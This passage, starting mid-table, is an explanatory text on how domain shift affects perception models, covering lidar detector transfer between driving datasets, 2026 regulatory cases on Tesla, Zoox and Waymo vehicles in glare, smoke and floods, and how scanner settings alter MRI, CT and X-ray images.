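| Argoverse | Miami, Pittsburgh | 4.51 × 1.96 × 1.69 | 22.2 | 37.1 | 42.8 |
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 4.64 × 1.96 × 1.73 | 8.8 | 15.8 | 20.5 |
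| Lyft | Palo Alto | 4.73 × 1.91 × 1.71 | 34.2 | 53.5 | 65.5 |
| Waymo | Phoenix, Mountain View, San Francisco | 4.80 × 2.11 × 1.79 | 12.6 | 49.4 | 67.7 |

The detector trained on KITTI, a German dataset, scored 12.6 on Waymo, compared with 67.7 for one trained on Waymo. A detector trained on Waymo also scored only 12.6 on KITTI.

Most of this loss came from differences in car size. Wang and colleagues point out that the best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup about 5 m long, while Germany's was a compact car of about 4 m. A lidar usually sees only the near side of a car, so a detector has to estimate the full length from the cars in its training data. If a detector trained on KITTI centres its box perfectly on an average Waymo car but gives it the average KITTI size, the predicted box of 9.6 m³ lies entirely inside the true box of 18.1 m³. The IoU is 0.53, so the car counts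 as missed.

Two further tests support this explanation. When the researchers lowered the IoU threshold below 0.4, detectors trained on the other datasets did about as well on KITTI as the detector trained on KITTI itself. When they corrected the size of each box that the German-trained detector had placed on a car in Waymo, keeping its bottom centre and orientation fixed, the score rose from 12.6 to 59.1. The detector had found most of the cars but misjudged their size, so the original score makes it look more dangerous than it was.

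The correction that Wang and colleagues propose, statistical normalization, needs only the average car size in the new country:

1. Subtract the average dimensions in the training data from those in the target domain. From KITTI to Waymo, the difference is 0.91 m in length, 0.49 m in width and 0.26 m in height.
2. Add these differences to the box of every labelled car in the training data.
3. Stretch the lidar points inside each old box to fit the new one, and put them back into the scene.
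4. Continue training the detector on the altered scenes.

This closed 60% to 72% of the gap in all four transfers from KITTI. It needs no labelled images from the new country, and averages from car sales figures worked almost as well as those from the datasets. Labelling ten scenes from the target dataset and training on them helped about as much.

Adding the size differences to the detector's final boxes is simpler, but it lowered the score in three of the four transfers. The German-trained detector already makes its boxes somewhat larger for larger cars, so adding the full difference makes them too large.

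These datasets differ in their lidars and labels as well as their countries. Argoverse labels Ford F-Series pickups as cars, nuScenes labels some of them as trucks, and Waymo puts all vehicles in one class, so some of the apparent difference between German and American cars comes from labelling rules. The sparse nuScenes lidar also limits any detector tested on it, including one trained on nuScenes. On a bird's-eye view, which ignores height, the nuScenes detector scored 40.2 on nuScenes but 67.7 on Lyft. Wang and colleagues conclude that sensor quality matters more in testing than in training.

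### Signs, markings and other road users

Lidar detectors for cars depend little on paint and colour, so the experiment above did not test several differences that matter to cameras. Most European warning signs are triangles with a red border, while American ones are yellow diamonds. Japan's stop sign is a red triangle pointing down. A sign classifier trained in one country may not have the right class for a sign in another, and the same round speed-limit sign can mean miles per hour in one country and kilometres per hour in another.

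Lane markings can be more confusing because the same colour means different things in different countries, which is an example of concept shift. In the United States, a yellow line separates opposing traffic. In Germany, yellow lines usually mark a temporary layout at roadworks and override the white ones. A network could detect every line correctly and still steer the car into the wrong lane.

Some effects of driving on the other side of the road are easier to prepare for. Researchers routinely mirror training images and lidar scans at random, which turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, so a car detector trains on both. Mirroring can't produce realistic signs, though, because it reverses their text. A planning system also doesn't learn from mirroring which lane it may use or which traffic light applies to it.

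Street layout affects which objects appear and where. Narrow streets bring parked cars and pedestrians closer to the camera, and vehicles at roundabouts appear at angles that are rare on a straight road. Vehicle types also vary by region. Auto-rickshaws are common in India but absent from German and American datasets, and a detector trained without them may label one as a car, split it into a person and a motorcycle, or miss it.

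### Correcting focal length

If the focal length is known, correcting for it is simple. The network estimates every distance as if the camera had a fixed virtual focal length, such as 1,000 pixels. Software then multiplies the estimate by the ratio of the real focal length to the virtual one. In the earlier example, 24 m × 1.25 gives the correct 30 m.

Another option is to shrink the image to 80% of its size, so that the car is 50 pixels tall again. Kuang and colleagues object that shrinking loses resolution, cropping discards part of the scene, and warping an image to imitate a different camera angle distorts its 3D structure. Rescaling the distance avoids these problems, but it does not correct for differences in the camera's height or direction, and it suits only detectors that estimate depth explicitly.

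Kuang and colleagues' method, CoIn3D, gives the network the missing information. For each pixel, it computes how far away a flat road would be and the direction the camera is looking, and passes these values to the network with the image. During training, it also builds a rough 3D model of each recorded scene and renders it from cameras with random positions and focal lengths. They report that the method improved transfer between nuScenes, Waymo and Lyft for three types of detector. It still requires accurate calibration, and the road values assume that the ground is flat.

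### Random object scaling and self-training

Statistical normalization requires the average car size in the target domain. *ST3D* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) removed this requirement by randomly resizing each labelled car in the training data, together with its lidar points. The detector then trains on cars of many sizes and has to rely more on the lidar points in each scan.

The method then uses self-training, in which the detector labels unlabelled scans from the target domain. It also predicts how well each of its boxes overlaps the real object, measured as intersection over union (IoU). Boxes with a predicted IoU of at least 0.6 become training labels, called pseudo-labels. Training ignores the areas marked by boxes between 0.25 and 0.6 and treats boxes below 0.25 as background. The method compares the new boxes with those from earlier rounds and keeps the more confident of each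 matching pair, so one bad round does less harm. The detector then trains on the pseudo-labels, and the process repeats.

A detector called SECOND-IoU, trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, had an average precision of 27.5 without adaptation. Random scaling alone raised it to 54.7, and the full method raised it to 61.8, compared with 73.5 for a detector trained on KITTI's labels. Self-training without random scaling reached only 34.8. Wrong box sizes in the first round of self-training become wrong labels in the next, and the follow-up paper, *ST3D++* (2021), also gives this as the reason for random scaling.

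ST3D helped much less when detectors trained on Waymo were adapted to nuScenes. It raised the score from 17.2 to 20.2, while training with nuScenes labels gave 34.9. Cars are similar in size in the two datasets, so correcting for size could help only a little. The larger obstacle is that nuScenes has sparser lidar.

### Thinning the training scans

To adapt a detector to a lidar that produces sparser scans, Wei and colleagues deleted beams and points from the training scans until they were about as dense as that lidar's scans. They trained the new detector on these thinned scans to reproduce the internal features of a teacher, a detector trained on denser scans. When the difference in density was large, they thinned the scans in stages.

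On KITTI scans with 16 beams, this raised PointPillars from 47.5 to 59.9. The test scans contained no more information than before, so at least 12 points of the earlier loss came from mismatch. ST3D lowered the score on the same scans to 42.4. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference in point density, which does not suit self-training.

When SECOND-IoU was trained on Waymo and tested on nuScenes, thinning the training scans raised its score from 17.2 to 22.9, and adding ST3D raised it to 24.5. That closes less than half of the gap to the 34.9 scored by a detector trained on nuScenes. Thinning also lowered the detector's score on Waymo's own full scans from 54.0 to 40.0, so a company that uses both lidars may need two detectors.

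Adding points to the sparse scans at test time would avoid this, but it reduced performance. On 32-beam KITTI scans, the score fell from 65.9 to 54.6 with interpolation and to 62.6 with a neural network designed for the task. Both methods added false points that distorted object shapes.

### Training on several lidars or camera rigs

Datasets from different lidars are hard to combine if they define objects differently. *UniFlow* (2025) describes a network that learns from several lidar datasets how points move between scans, a task that doesn't require class names. Training on the combined data improved the network's results both on those datasets and on unfamiliar ones. *UniFlow* notes that similar attempts at detection and segmentation have often failed to beat training on a single dataset, and suggests that inconsistent class definitions are the cause.

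Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita avoided that problem in *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025). At TIER IV, a Japanese self-driving company, they collected data from a robotaxi and a bus in the same region and labelled both by the same rules. The taxi has a 128-beam lidar on its roof and smaller ones around it. The bus has its lidars at the front, rear and front corners, because a single roof lidar would leave blind spots along the sides of such a large vehicle.

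A detector trained only on taxi data scored 53.1 mAP on data from the bus, while one trained only on bus data scored 62.0. Training on both gave 64.5, and further training on bus data, with some layers frozen, gave 65.6. Combining the data also raised the score on taxi data from 58.6 to 63.3. Pseudo-labels lowered the taxi-trained detector's score on bus data from 53.1 to 52.0, mainly because the detector became worse at finding pedestrians and bicycles.

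The gap between taxi and bus may be due largely to the taxi data, which probably contained too few buses or too little variety among them. Tanaka and colleagues attribute the gap to the arrangement of the lidars, but the bus class accounts for almost 90% of the difference in mAP between the taxi-trained and jointly trained detectors. In the bus's scans, the taxi-trained detector scored 36.4 on that class and the jointly trained one scored 86.6, while the average difference over the other four classes was only 1.7 points. The taxi-trained detector was also poor at finding buses in the taxi's own scans, scoring 49.7, which rose to 66.4 when the researchers added the data from the bus.

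Results from 2026 are mixed when the target sensor is absent from training. *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (2026) describes a segmentation network that also learns from a denser version of each scene, built from accumulated lidar points. The method improved transfers between nuScenes and Waymo by 8% and 7%, but slightly worsened transfers to and from KITTI. *Into the LidarVerse* (2026) reports that one network trained on 32-, 64- and 128-beam lidars reconstructed scans from each better than networks trained on a single lidar. It also worked on scans from a dataset it wasn't trained on. But reconstruction is easier to share between sensors than object detection, because it doesn't need agreed labels.

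Bader and colleagues trained one of their detectors, BEVFusion, on a mixture of data from six camera rigs, each supplying a sixth of the usual amount. On three unseen rigs, it scored 38%, 48% and 71% lower than detectors trained on those rigs. Training on the mixture worked better on average than training on one rig, but not better than training on the best single rig. The mixture might do better with more data from each rig.

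### Objects missing from the training data

Correcting geometry changes the size, density or position of objects already in the training data. Stretching the recorded cars or thinning the scans can't add a type of vehicle that nobody recorded, such as an auto-rickshaw.

Self-training may make such gaps worse. If a detector gives an unfamiliar vehicle a low score, ST3D treats it as background, and the next round of training teaches the detector to ignore it. If the detector confidently mistakes the vehicle for a car, the wrong label enters the training data.

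Labelled examples are more reliable, and few may be needed. When Tanaka and colleagues trained their taxi detector further on 10% of the bus data, its score on buses rose from 36.4 to 70.9. Its overall score reached 61.8, almost as high as that of a detector trained on all the bus data.

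## How have these conditions led to crashes and recalls?

In 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) dealt with cases in which Tesla, Zoox and Waymo cars drove into glare, fog, dust, smoke or flood water. In such cases, the software may have missed an object, failed to detect that the sensors' view was obscured, or detected the hazard and responded badly. More training images might help with a missed object, but a bad response may require a change to the software's driving rules.

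### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. FSD relies only on cameras, so Tesla added software, called the degradation detection system, that is supposed to warn the driver when the cameras' view has deteriorated.

NHTSA began investigating that software in October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. According to Electrek (2026), this is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that opened the analysis, lists nine crashes and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million in the earlier stage.

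In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A late warning can be almost useless. A car traveling at 65 miles per hour (105 km/h) on dry asphalt needs about 88 m to stop if the driver reacts in one second, according to the stopping-distance formula that Vassilev and colleagues use. At that speed, the car covers 88 m in three seconds. If the warning comes one second before the car would hit a stationary obstacle, the driver reaches the brake at the moment of impact.

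News reports differ on how many people were hurt. Electrek lists one death and one injury, while Infostart's *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026), a Hungarian article based on a Reuters report, lists one fatal crash and two with injuries. NHTSA's table lists two injury incidents, one injured person, one fatal incident and one death. The fatal crash is probably one of the two injury incidents, which would make the total one person killed and one injured. The person killed was a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

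That crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. According to the agency's documents, Tesla's own analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. By the same analysis, it would have made no difference to the other six.

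The number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents. The agency's definition of reduced visibility covers only conditions a car can't clear for itself, so it leaves out ordinary darkness and rain, which headlamps and wipers may deal with. In tests by Mahin and colleagues, darkness reduced object detectors' performance the most.

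On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several concern the "FSD Degraded" alert. In 2024 Tesla changed its colour from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA asks why, and whether Tesla tested how well drivers noticed the new version. It also asks about changes Tesla made to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility. Software that reacts less readily to a hazy image will brake for fewer phantom obstacles but may also miss more real ones.

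NHTSA also asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the datasets that Tesla used to train and test two versions of its visibility software. No counts are publicly known, so nobody outside Tesla and the agency can tell whether these conditions were rare in training. Even if they were, that might not have caused the crashes, because no amount of training would let a network find a car that glare has erased from the image. The software could still learn to detect that part of its view was missing.

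In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla described a "direct photon-counting" capability that, in NHTSA's summary, eliminates the degradation that glare causes. This presumably means that the network receives the sensor's raw values instead of a processed picture. That could preserve faint detail that processing discards, but it would not help where glare has already saturated the pixels. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the test results and a list of the cars that have the capability.

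The investigation was still open in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but on 6 August NHTSA (2026) gave it until 23 September to answer the question about unnecessary braking. The public may learn little from the answers, since Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, published after the March upgrade, reported that nearly all of the 55 documents in the online file were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

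### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar?

Tesla announced in May 2021 that it would remove the forward radar from the Model 3 and Model Y. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, has argued that cameras and a good enough neural network should be sufficient because people drive with their eyes. He has also argued that extra sensors can make a car less safe. If the radar indicates an obstacle and the camera does not, the software has to choose which signal to use. A radar echo from a bridge or a metal sign can make the car brake unnecessarily, but ignoring the radar whenever the two disagree would remove most of its value. Cameras are also cheaper than lidar.

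Critics of camera-only systems point out that cameras, radar and lidar fail in different conditions. Radar, for example, can still detect a car that fog, dust or low sun hides from a camera. The critics therefore see disagreement between sensors as useful. If the radar detects a vehicle 60 m ahead where the camera shows an empty road, the software has good reason to suspect that the camera's view is degraded. In a car with only cameras, the software has to detect this from the degraded images themselves.

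快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting, reports that Tesla's own engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, but Musk overruled them. It adds that Musk later conceded in a private message that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but he considered no available radar good enough. Tesla has also given NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of a camera-only system and has asked for all related material. The document's content is not public, and its title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla knew.

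The history of unnecessary braking, one of Tesla's reasons for distrusting radar, doesn't clearly favor either radar or cameras alone. According to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026), complaints about sudden slowing rose when Tesla switched to cameras alone in 2021. They also rose after Tesla announced a recall for phantom braking that year, so publicity may account for part of the increase. Tesla released software updates in 2022 to reduce the problem. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before it closed the case. Removing radar evidently didn't end false braking by itself, but the camera-only system improved a great deal with better software.

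The nine crashes in EA26002 are good evidence that Tesla's combination of cameras and warnings can fail in glare, fog and dust, but they can't show how often it fails compared with a car that also has radar. Comparing the two would require the number of crashes per mile in poor visibility for both kinds of car. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by weather, so Tesla's answer won't provide that rate.

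It is also uncertain whether radar would have prevented these crashes. In the cases where FSD lost the vehicle ahead, radar might well have detected it, since cars reflect radio waves strongly. But many driver-assistance systems ignore radar echoes from stationary objects to avoid braking for bridges and signs, so whether radar would have helped depends partly on whether the vehicle was moving. Experiments that remove one sensor at a time from the same car are a better way to measure what each sensor contributes.

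### Zoox and heavy smoke

Robotaxis from Zoox, which Amazon owns, carry cameras, radar and lidar, but one drove into thick smoke on 20 June 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox's defect notice to the regulator, describes the event. The empty car entered a fire scene obscured by heavy smoke, which emergency crews had not yet marked off with cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote employee then guided it as it reversed, and the crews placed cones across two of the three lanes. Nobody was hurt. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the event in Las Vegas.

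Zoox recalled all 105 vehicles that used the software. The first version of the NHTSA filing, dated 8 July, lists a promised software update and an interim step to keep cars away from active fires. Zoox released the new software to the whole fleet on 15 July. Robotaxi recalls are usually software updates like this one, because the company owns the cars and can install the software without asking anyone to visit a garage.

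Zoox described the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" in certain situations. The main fault was therefore probably a failure to detect the loss of visibility, although the wording also covers the response. The hard braking suggests that the car did detect a problem, but too late to stay out of the scene. Zoox did not mention a person or a fire engine in the smoke, so it is unknown whether the car also failed to detect either.

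The filing does not establish that training data caused the failure. Zoox investigated the root cause for more than two weeks but left the cause field blank, and described the update as an improvement to an existing ability to detect smoke. Engineers could have made that improvement by training on more images of smoke, by lowering the confidence at which the car reacts, or by changing what the car does after it detects smoke.

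Zoox said this was its only event of this kind, but NHTSA saw a wider problem with driverless cars at emergency scenes. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that a week before the recall became public, the country's top road-safety official had told companies to deal with a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers.

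### Waymo and flooded roads

Waymo's first flooding case of 2026 was a different kind of failure, because the car detected the hazard. On 20 April, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected water that it might be unable to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept the car into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

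Waymo's recall covers 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Waymo defined the defect as slowing, but not stopping, when a flooded lane on a higher-speed road may be impassable. Even with a better water detector, the car would need a rule for how certain it must be that water is shallow before it enters. Waymo, like Zoox, left the cause blank, and nothing in the filing indicates that the training data had too few flood images.

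The response may have been wrong because depth is hard to judge. Calm water reflects the sky and hides the road, so 5 cm and 50 cm of water can look the same to a camera. Glen Chou, a researcher at Georgia Tech, said in WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026) that self-driving cars typically struggle to estimate precisely how deep a puddle is. A detailed map of the road's height could help. If the sensors locate the water's edge, the greatest depth is the difference between the road's height there and its height at the lowest point. This estimate would be too low if the flood had washed away the road surface.

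As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes on the day of the accident to restrict where and when its cars could drive, keeping them away from places where floods were likely. In its 11 May reply, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the permanent remedy was still in development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended filing.

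The restrictions did not prevent further incidents. During heavy rain in Atlanta on 20 May, an empty Waymo stalled on North Avenue in water that reached almost to its headlights. Another Waymo, carrying a journalist, got out of one pool of water and then drove into a second, and the ride left her stranded. She told WSB-TV that the car slowed less than she expected before the second pool. The April restrictions concerned higher-speed roads, so they may not have covered these streets. Waymo then paused service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin, but soon resumed it in some of those cities.

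Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several Waymo cars caused traffic jams in the city on 18 November because they could not get through flooded streets. One blocked a flooded junction at Oak and Cole Streets, according to The Machine Record, a registry of incidents involving automated systems (*Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, but it did not pause the whole Bay Area service until about 11 a.m.

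These later incidents are harder to classify than the one in San Antonio. A car that stops in front of deep water may have detected the hazard and responded cautiously, even if it then blocks traffic. If a car stalls in the water, it may have failed to detect the water, misjudged its depth, or followed the same faulty rule as the car in San Antonio. Distinguishing these possibilities would require the car's own record of what it detected and when, not just news photographs and passengers' accounts.

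Waymo has prepared for snow more gradually. The company says it has driven test cars through winter weather in places such as Michigan's Upper Peninsula and upstate New York, equipped its newest sensors to stay clear of snow and ice, and developed software that recognises slippery surfaces and slows the car. In principle, this addresses all three faults, because clean sensors find more objects, a surface check helps the car notice bad conditions, and slowing down is a better response to them. But Waymo's account doesn't measure how safe the cars are in snow, and recognising a dangerous surface and slowing down was not enough to keep the car in San Antonio safe.

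### Keeping a car within its limits

An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, which may include the type of road, the area, the speed, the time of day and the weather. A company that can't make its cars handle floods can exclude flooded roads from the domain, as Waymo did when it narrowed the "approved scope of operation" after the San Antonio accident.

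When a car using FSD reaches the edge of its domain, the driver has to take over, so the car must warn the driver early enough to react. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had met conditions it could not handle. The agency also questions whether Tesla's publicity misleads drivers about those limits, and cites a post by Musk claiming that FSD "can operate in all conditions". A robotaxi has no driver to warn, so it must stop somewhere safe by itself. The incidents in San Francisco suggest that this is difficult when the street is flooded.

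In both kinds of car, the system must detect when it has left its domain, but the conditions that hide objects can also prevent it from doing so. An object detector produces no box when the road is empty, and it may also produce none when fog hides the car ahead. Unless other software measures how far the camera can see, the rest of the system cannot distinguish between the two situations. NHTSA asked Tesla to list the low-visibility conditions that FSD cannot detect, but engineers can list only those they have already discovered.

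Weather forecasts and flood maps avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on the car's sensors. A company can use them to keep its cars off a road before any reach the water. But a forecast covers a wide area and several hours, while a blocked drain can flood a single junction in minutes. The company therefore has to choose between suspending service on many streets that are still dry and letting some cars end up in the water.

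The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, gives manufacturers a process for finding such limits before they cause an accident. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning safety from hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, such as when dust blocks a working camera's view. A broken camera falls under a different standard, ISO 26262.

Under ISO 21448, engineers look for weaknesses in the design and for the triggering conditions that expose them, such as low sun in front of a camera. They estimate the risk, then improve the system or restrict its use, and test it again. The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Tests of known hazards show whether a fix works. Finding unknown hazards requires varied road tests, simulation and continued monitoring after the cars enter service. The Zoox recall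 concerned smoke at a fire scene without cones, a hazard that may have been unknown to the company until June 2026.

Rare conditions make that search slow. If smoky fire scenes are independent and the chance of failure is the same at each, a fleet with a 10% failure rate would still drive past 30 of them without a mistake about once in 24 tries. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% would require about 300 scenes without a failure, and a fleet of 105 cars may take years to encounter that many.

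## How do scanners and imaging protocols change a medical image?

People choose most of the conditions that change a medical image. A radiographer selects a protocol, a manufacturer writes the software that turns measurements into an image, and a laboratory decides how long to stain tissue. Two hospitals can therefore produce quite different images of the same patient. The differences can be largest in MRI because standard MRI images, unlike CT images, have no fixed brightness scale.

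### How MRI settings change contrast

In an MRI scanner, a strong magnet aligns some of the body's hydrogen nuclei with its field. A radio pulse tips them sideways, and they then give off a faint radio signal. The signal fades with a time constant T2, while the nuclei realign with the magnet more slowly, with a time constant T1. Both times depend on the tissue. In a spin-echo scan, one of the standard types, the signal S from a tissue is

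S = A · ρ · (1 − exp(−TR/T1)) · exp(−TE/T2)

Here ρ is the density of hydrogen nuclei, most of which belong to water. TR, the repetition time, is the interval between one pulse and the next. TE, the echo time, is the delay between a pulse and the measurement. The operator sets both. *The choroid plexus water density* uses this equation and describes A as a scaling factor specific to each scan, so the brightness scale isn't fixed.

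The term in brackets is the share of the signal that has recovered since the previous pulse, so a short TR favours tissue with a short T1. The last term is the share that remains when the scanner measures it, so a long TE favours tissue with a long T2.

*Fast whole brain relaxometry with Magnetic Resonance Spin TomogrAphy in Time-domain (MR-STAT)* reports average T1 and T2 values for 49 people at 3 tesla. T1 was 1,086 milliseconds in grey matter and 658 milliseconds in white matter, and T2 was 74 milliseconds in grey matter and 48 milliseconds in white matter. Hydrogen density is fairly uniform across tissues, according to *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*, so the table sets ρ and A to 1 for both tissues.

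| Settings | Grey matter | White matter | Brighter tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 500 ms, TE 15 ms | 0.37 × 0.82 = 0.30 | 0.53 × 0.73 = 0.39 | White |
| TR 4,000 ms, TE 100 ms | 0.97 × 0.26 = 0.25 | 1.00 × 0.12 = 0.12 | Grey |

White matter is 29% brighter than grey matter in the first image, which radiologists call T1-weighted, and half as bright in the second, which they call T2-weighted. Grey matter holds more water, but not 29% more, so white matter would still be brighter in the first image. *Relaxation time of brain tissue in the elderly assessed by synthetic MRI* reports much longer times, of 1,747 and 104 milliseconds for grey matter and 904 and 70 for white. The order still reverses with those values, which give grey and white matter a brightness of 0.22 and 0.34 at the first settings, and 0.34 and 0.24 at the second.

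Hospitals rarely give a T1-weighted scan to a model that expects a T2-weighted one, but scans of the same type also differ. *Deep learning-based automatic field of view planning for prostate MRI* describes three sets of T2-weighted prostate scans in which TR ranged from 2,940 to 8,060 milliseconds and TE from 78 to 169 milliseconds. If we ignore T1, a tissue with a T2 of 74 milliseconds would be 1.8 times as bright as one with a T2 of 48 milliseconds at the shortest TE, and 3.4 times as bright at the longest.

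Researchers often rescale each scan to the same average brightness and spread of brightness values. This removes differences in overall brightness and contrast, but it can't restore the tissues' order from dark to bright or the relative gaps in brightness between several tissues. *Domain Shift in Echocardiography* predicted how much accuracy networks would lose between groups of heart ultrasound images. The predictions were about equally good with and without rescaling, which suggests that brightness and contrast were not the main source of the differences between the groups.

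### Field strength, coils and manufacturers' software

T1 tends to lengthen as the magnet gets stronger, so the same TR and TE give different contrast on different machines. In *In vivo T1 and T2 relaxation time maps of brain tissue*, O'Reilly and Webb (2021) took measurements at an extremely low field strength, 50 millitesla, which is a sixtieth of 3 tesla. T1 was 327 milliseconds in grey matter and 275 in white matter, and T2 was 102 milliseconds in both. With a TR of 500 milliseconds and a TE of 15, white matter would be only 7% brighter than grey. With a TR of 4,000 milliseconds and a TE of 100, the two would look the same except for differences caused by their water content.

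Most hospital MRI scanners have a field strength of 1.5 or 3 tesla, and a stronger magnet gives a cleaner signal. *Development and clinical utility analysis of a prostate zonal segmentation model* found higher Dice scores on scans from the same manufacturer's scanners as the training scans. For the central part of the prostate, scores were also higher at 3 tesla.

The coils that send the pulse and receive the signal add uneven shading. *An MR technique for simultaneous quantitative imaging of water content* gives an equation for a related type of scan, in which the signal is proportional to the coil's sensitivity at each point and to the sine of the angle by which the pulse tips the nuclei. If the pulse is 20% too weak somewhere, a planned angle of 90° becomes 72°, which reduces the signal by 5%. If the receiving coil is 20% less sensitive there, the signal falls by the full 20%. Tissue near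 the coil therefore looks brighter than the same tissue further away. Some hospitals image the prostate with a coil in the rectum, which presses on the gland and changes its shape as well as its brightness.

The manufacturer's software then combines the signals from the coils, corrects distortions, reduces noise and often interpolates extra pixels. Hospitals can't easily undo these steps, because much of the software is proprietary.

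### CT has a scale, but its images still vary

From a CT scanner's measurements, software computes μ, the degree to which the body weakens X-rays, at each point. It then expresses the result relative to water:

CT number = 1,000 × (μ − μ_water)/μ_water

On any well-calibrated CT scanner, water measures 0 Hounsfield units and air about −1,000. A network therefore receives roughly the same values for a large block of fat or muscle from one scanner to another. Small structures, edges and texture vary more.

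Slice thickness affects a CT image because each pixel averages the tissue through the full thickness of the slice. Suppose a lung nodule 4 mm across has a CT number of 30, and the lung around it has a CT number of −850. In a 1 mm slice through the middle of the nodule, the pixel at its centre has a value of 30. In a 5 mm slice that contains the whole nodule, that value is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × (−850) = −146. The same nodule therefore looks fainter and less solid in the thicker slice.

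The reconstruction kernel is a filter that the software applies to the measurements. A sharp kernel keeps fine detail and noise, and a soft one smooths both. Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, isolated the kernel's effect by running a nodule detector on pairs of images computed from the same raw data, one with a soft kernel and one with a sharp kernel. Over 155 nodules, the detector's reported diameter changed by 0.27 mm on average. For eight nodules (5%), the change crossed the 6 mm or 8 mm limit that radiologists use to decide on follow-up. In a larger set of 367 nodules, 12% of those between 6 and 10 mm changed category, and none of those above 10 mm did.

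The detector's confidence hardly changed between the two kernels, but Soliman compared only nodules that the detector found with both, so the comparison excluded any nodule it missed with one.

Lowering the radiation dose adds noise because fewer photons arrive, as happens when a camera is used in the dark. Large patients and dense regions such as the shoulders and pelvis absorb more photons, which adds more noise. In Soliman's simulations, extra noise lowered the detector's confidence, mostly for nodules under 6 mm, but did not affect their measured size. These results are less certain than those from the paired images. Simulating a kernel change shifted measured diameters by about 1 mm, nearly four times the real effect, so the simulated noise may be unrealistic too.

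Newer reconstruction methods can remove much of this noise. In *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Qurashi (2026) traces the change from filtered back projection, which applies one fixed filter, to iterative methods, which repeatedly correct the image using models of noise or of the scanner. At strong settings, iterative methods can leave a blotchy or plastic-like texture. Neural networks trained to turn noisy low-dose scans into cleaner ones now do some of the reconstruction. Qurashi warns that at very low doses or strong settings these networks may erase subtle findings or create structures that don't exist, and that they can affect other AI models that analyse the images.

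A diagnostic network may therefore receive images that another network has already altered. The reconstruction network may itself do worse on patients or doses unlike those in its training data. The image file does not always show which reconstruction method was used. Soliman found the same kernel label, "STANDARD", on images from filtered back projection and from an iterative method.

### X-ray processing, stains and slide scanners

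An ordinary X-ray image has no equivalent of the CT number. The detector records how much radiation reaches each pixel, and software then adjusts the brightness curve, sharpens edges and suppresses noise. In Health Imaging's *Even AI struggles to work under stress, study suggests*, researchers who tested a model on X-rays of children's hands say this processing is not standardized and may be an overlooked source of error. A higher tube voltage also reduces the contrast between bone and soft tissue, because more energetic X-rays pass through bone more easily.

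*Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) compared 11 AI models and human readers across seven variables, including tube voltage, exposure, compression force and breast thickness. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads*, the variables affected both the models and the radiologists. Breast thickness depends on the woman as well as the compression, so the variables reflect differences between patients as well as machine settings.

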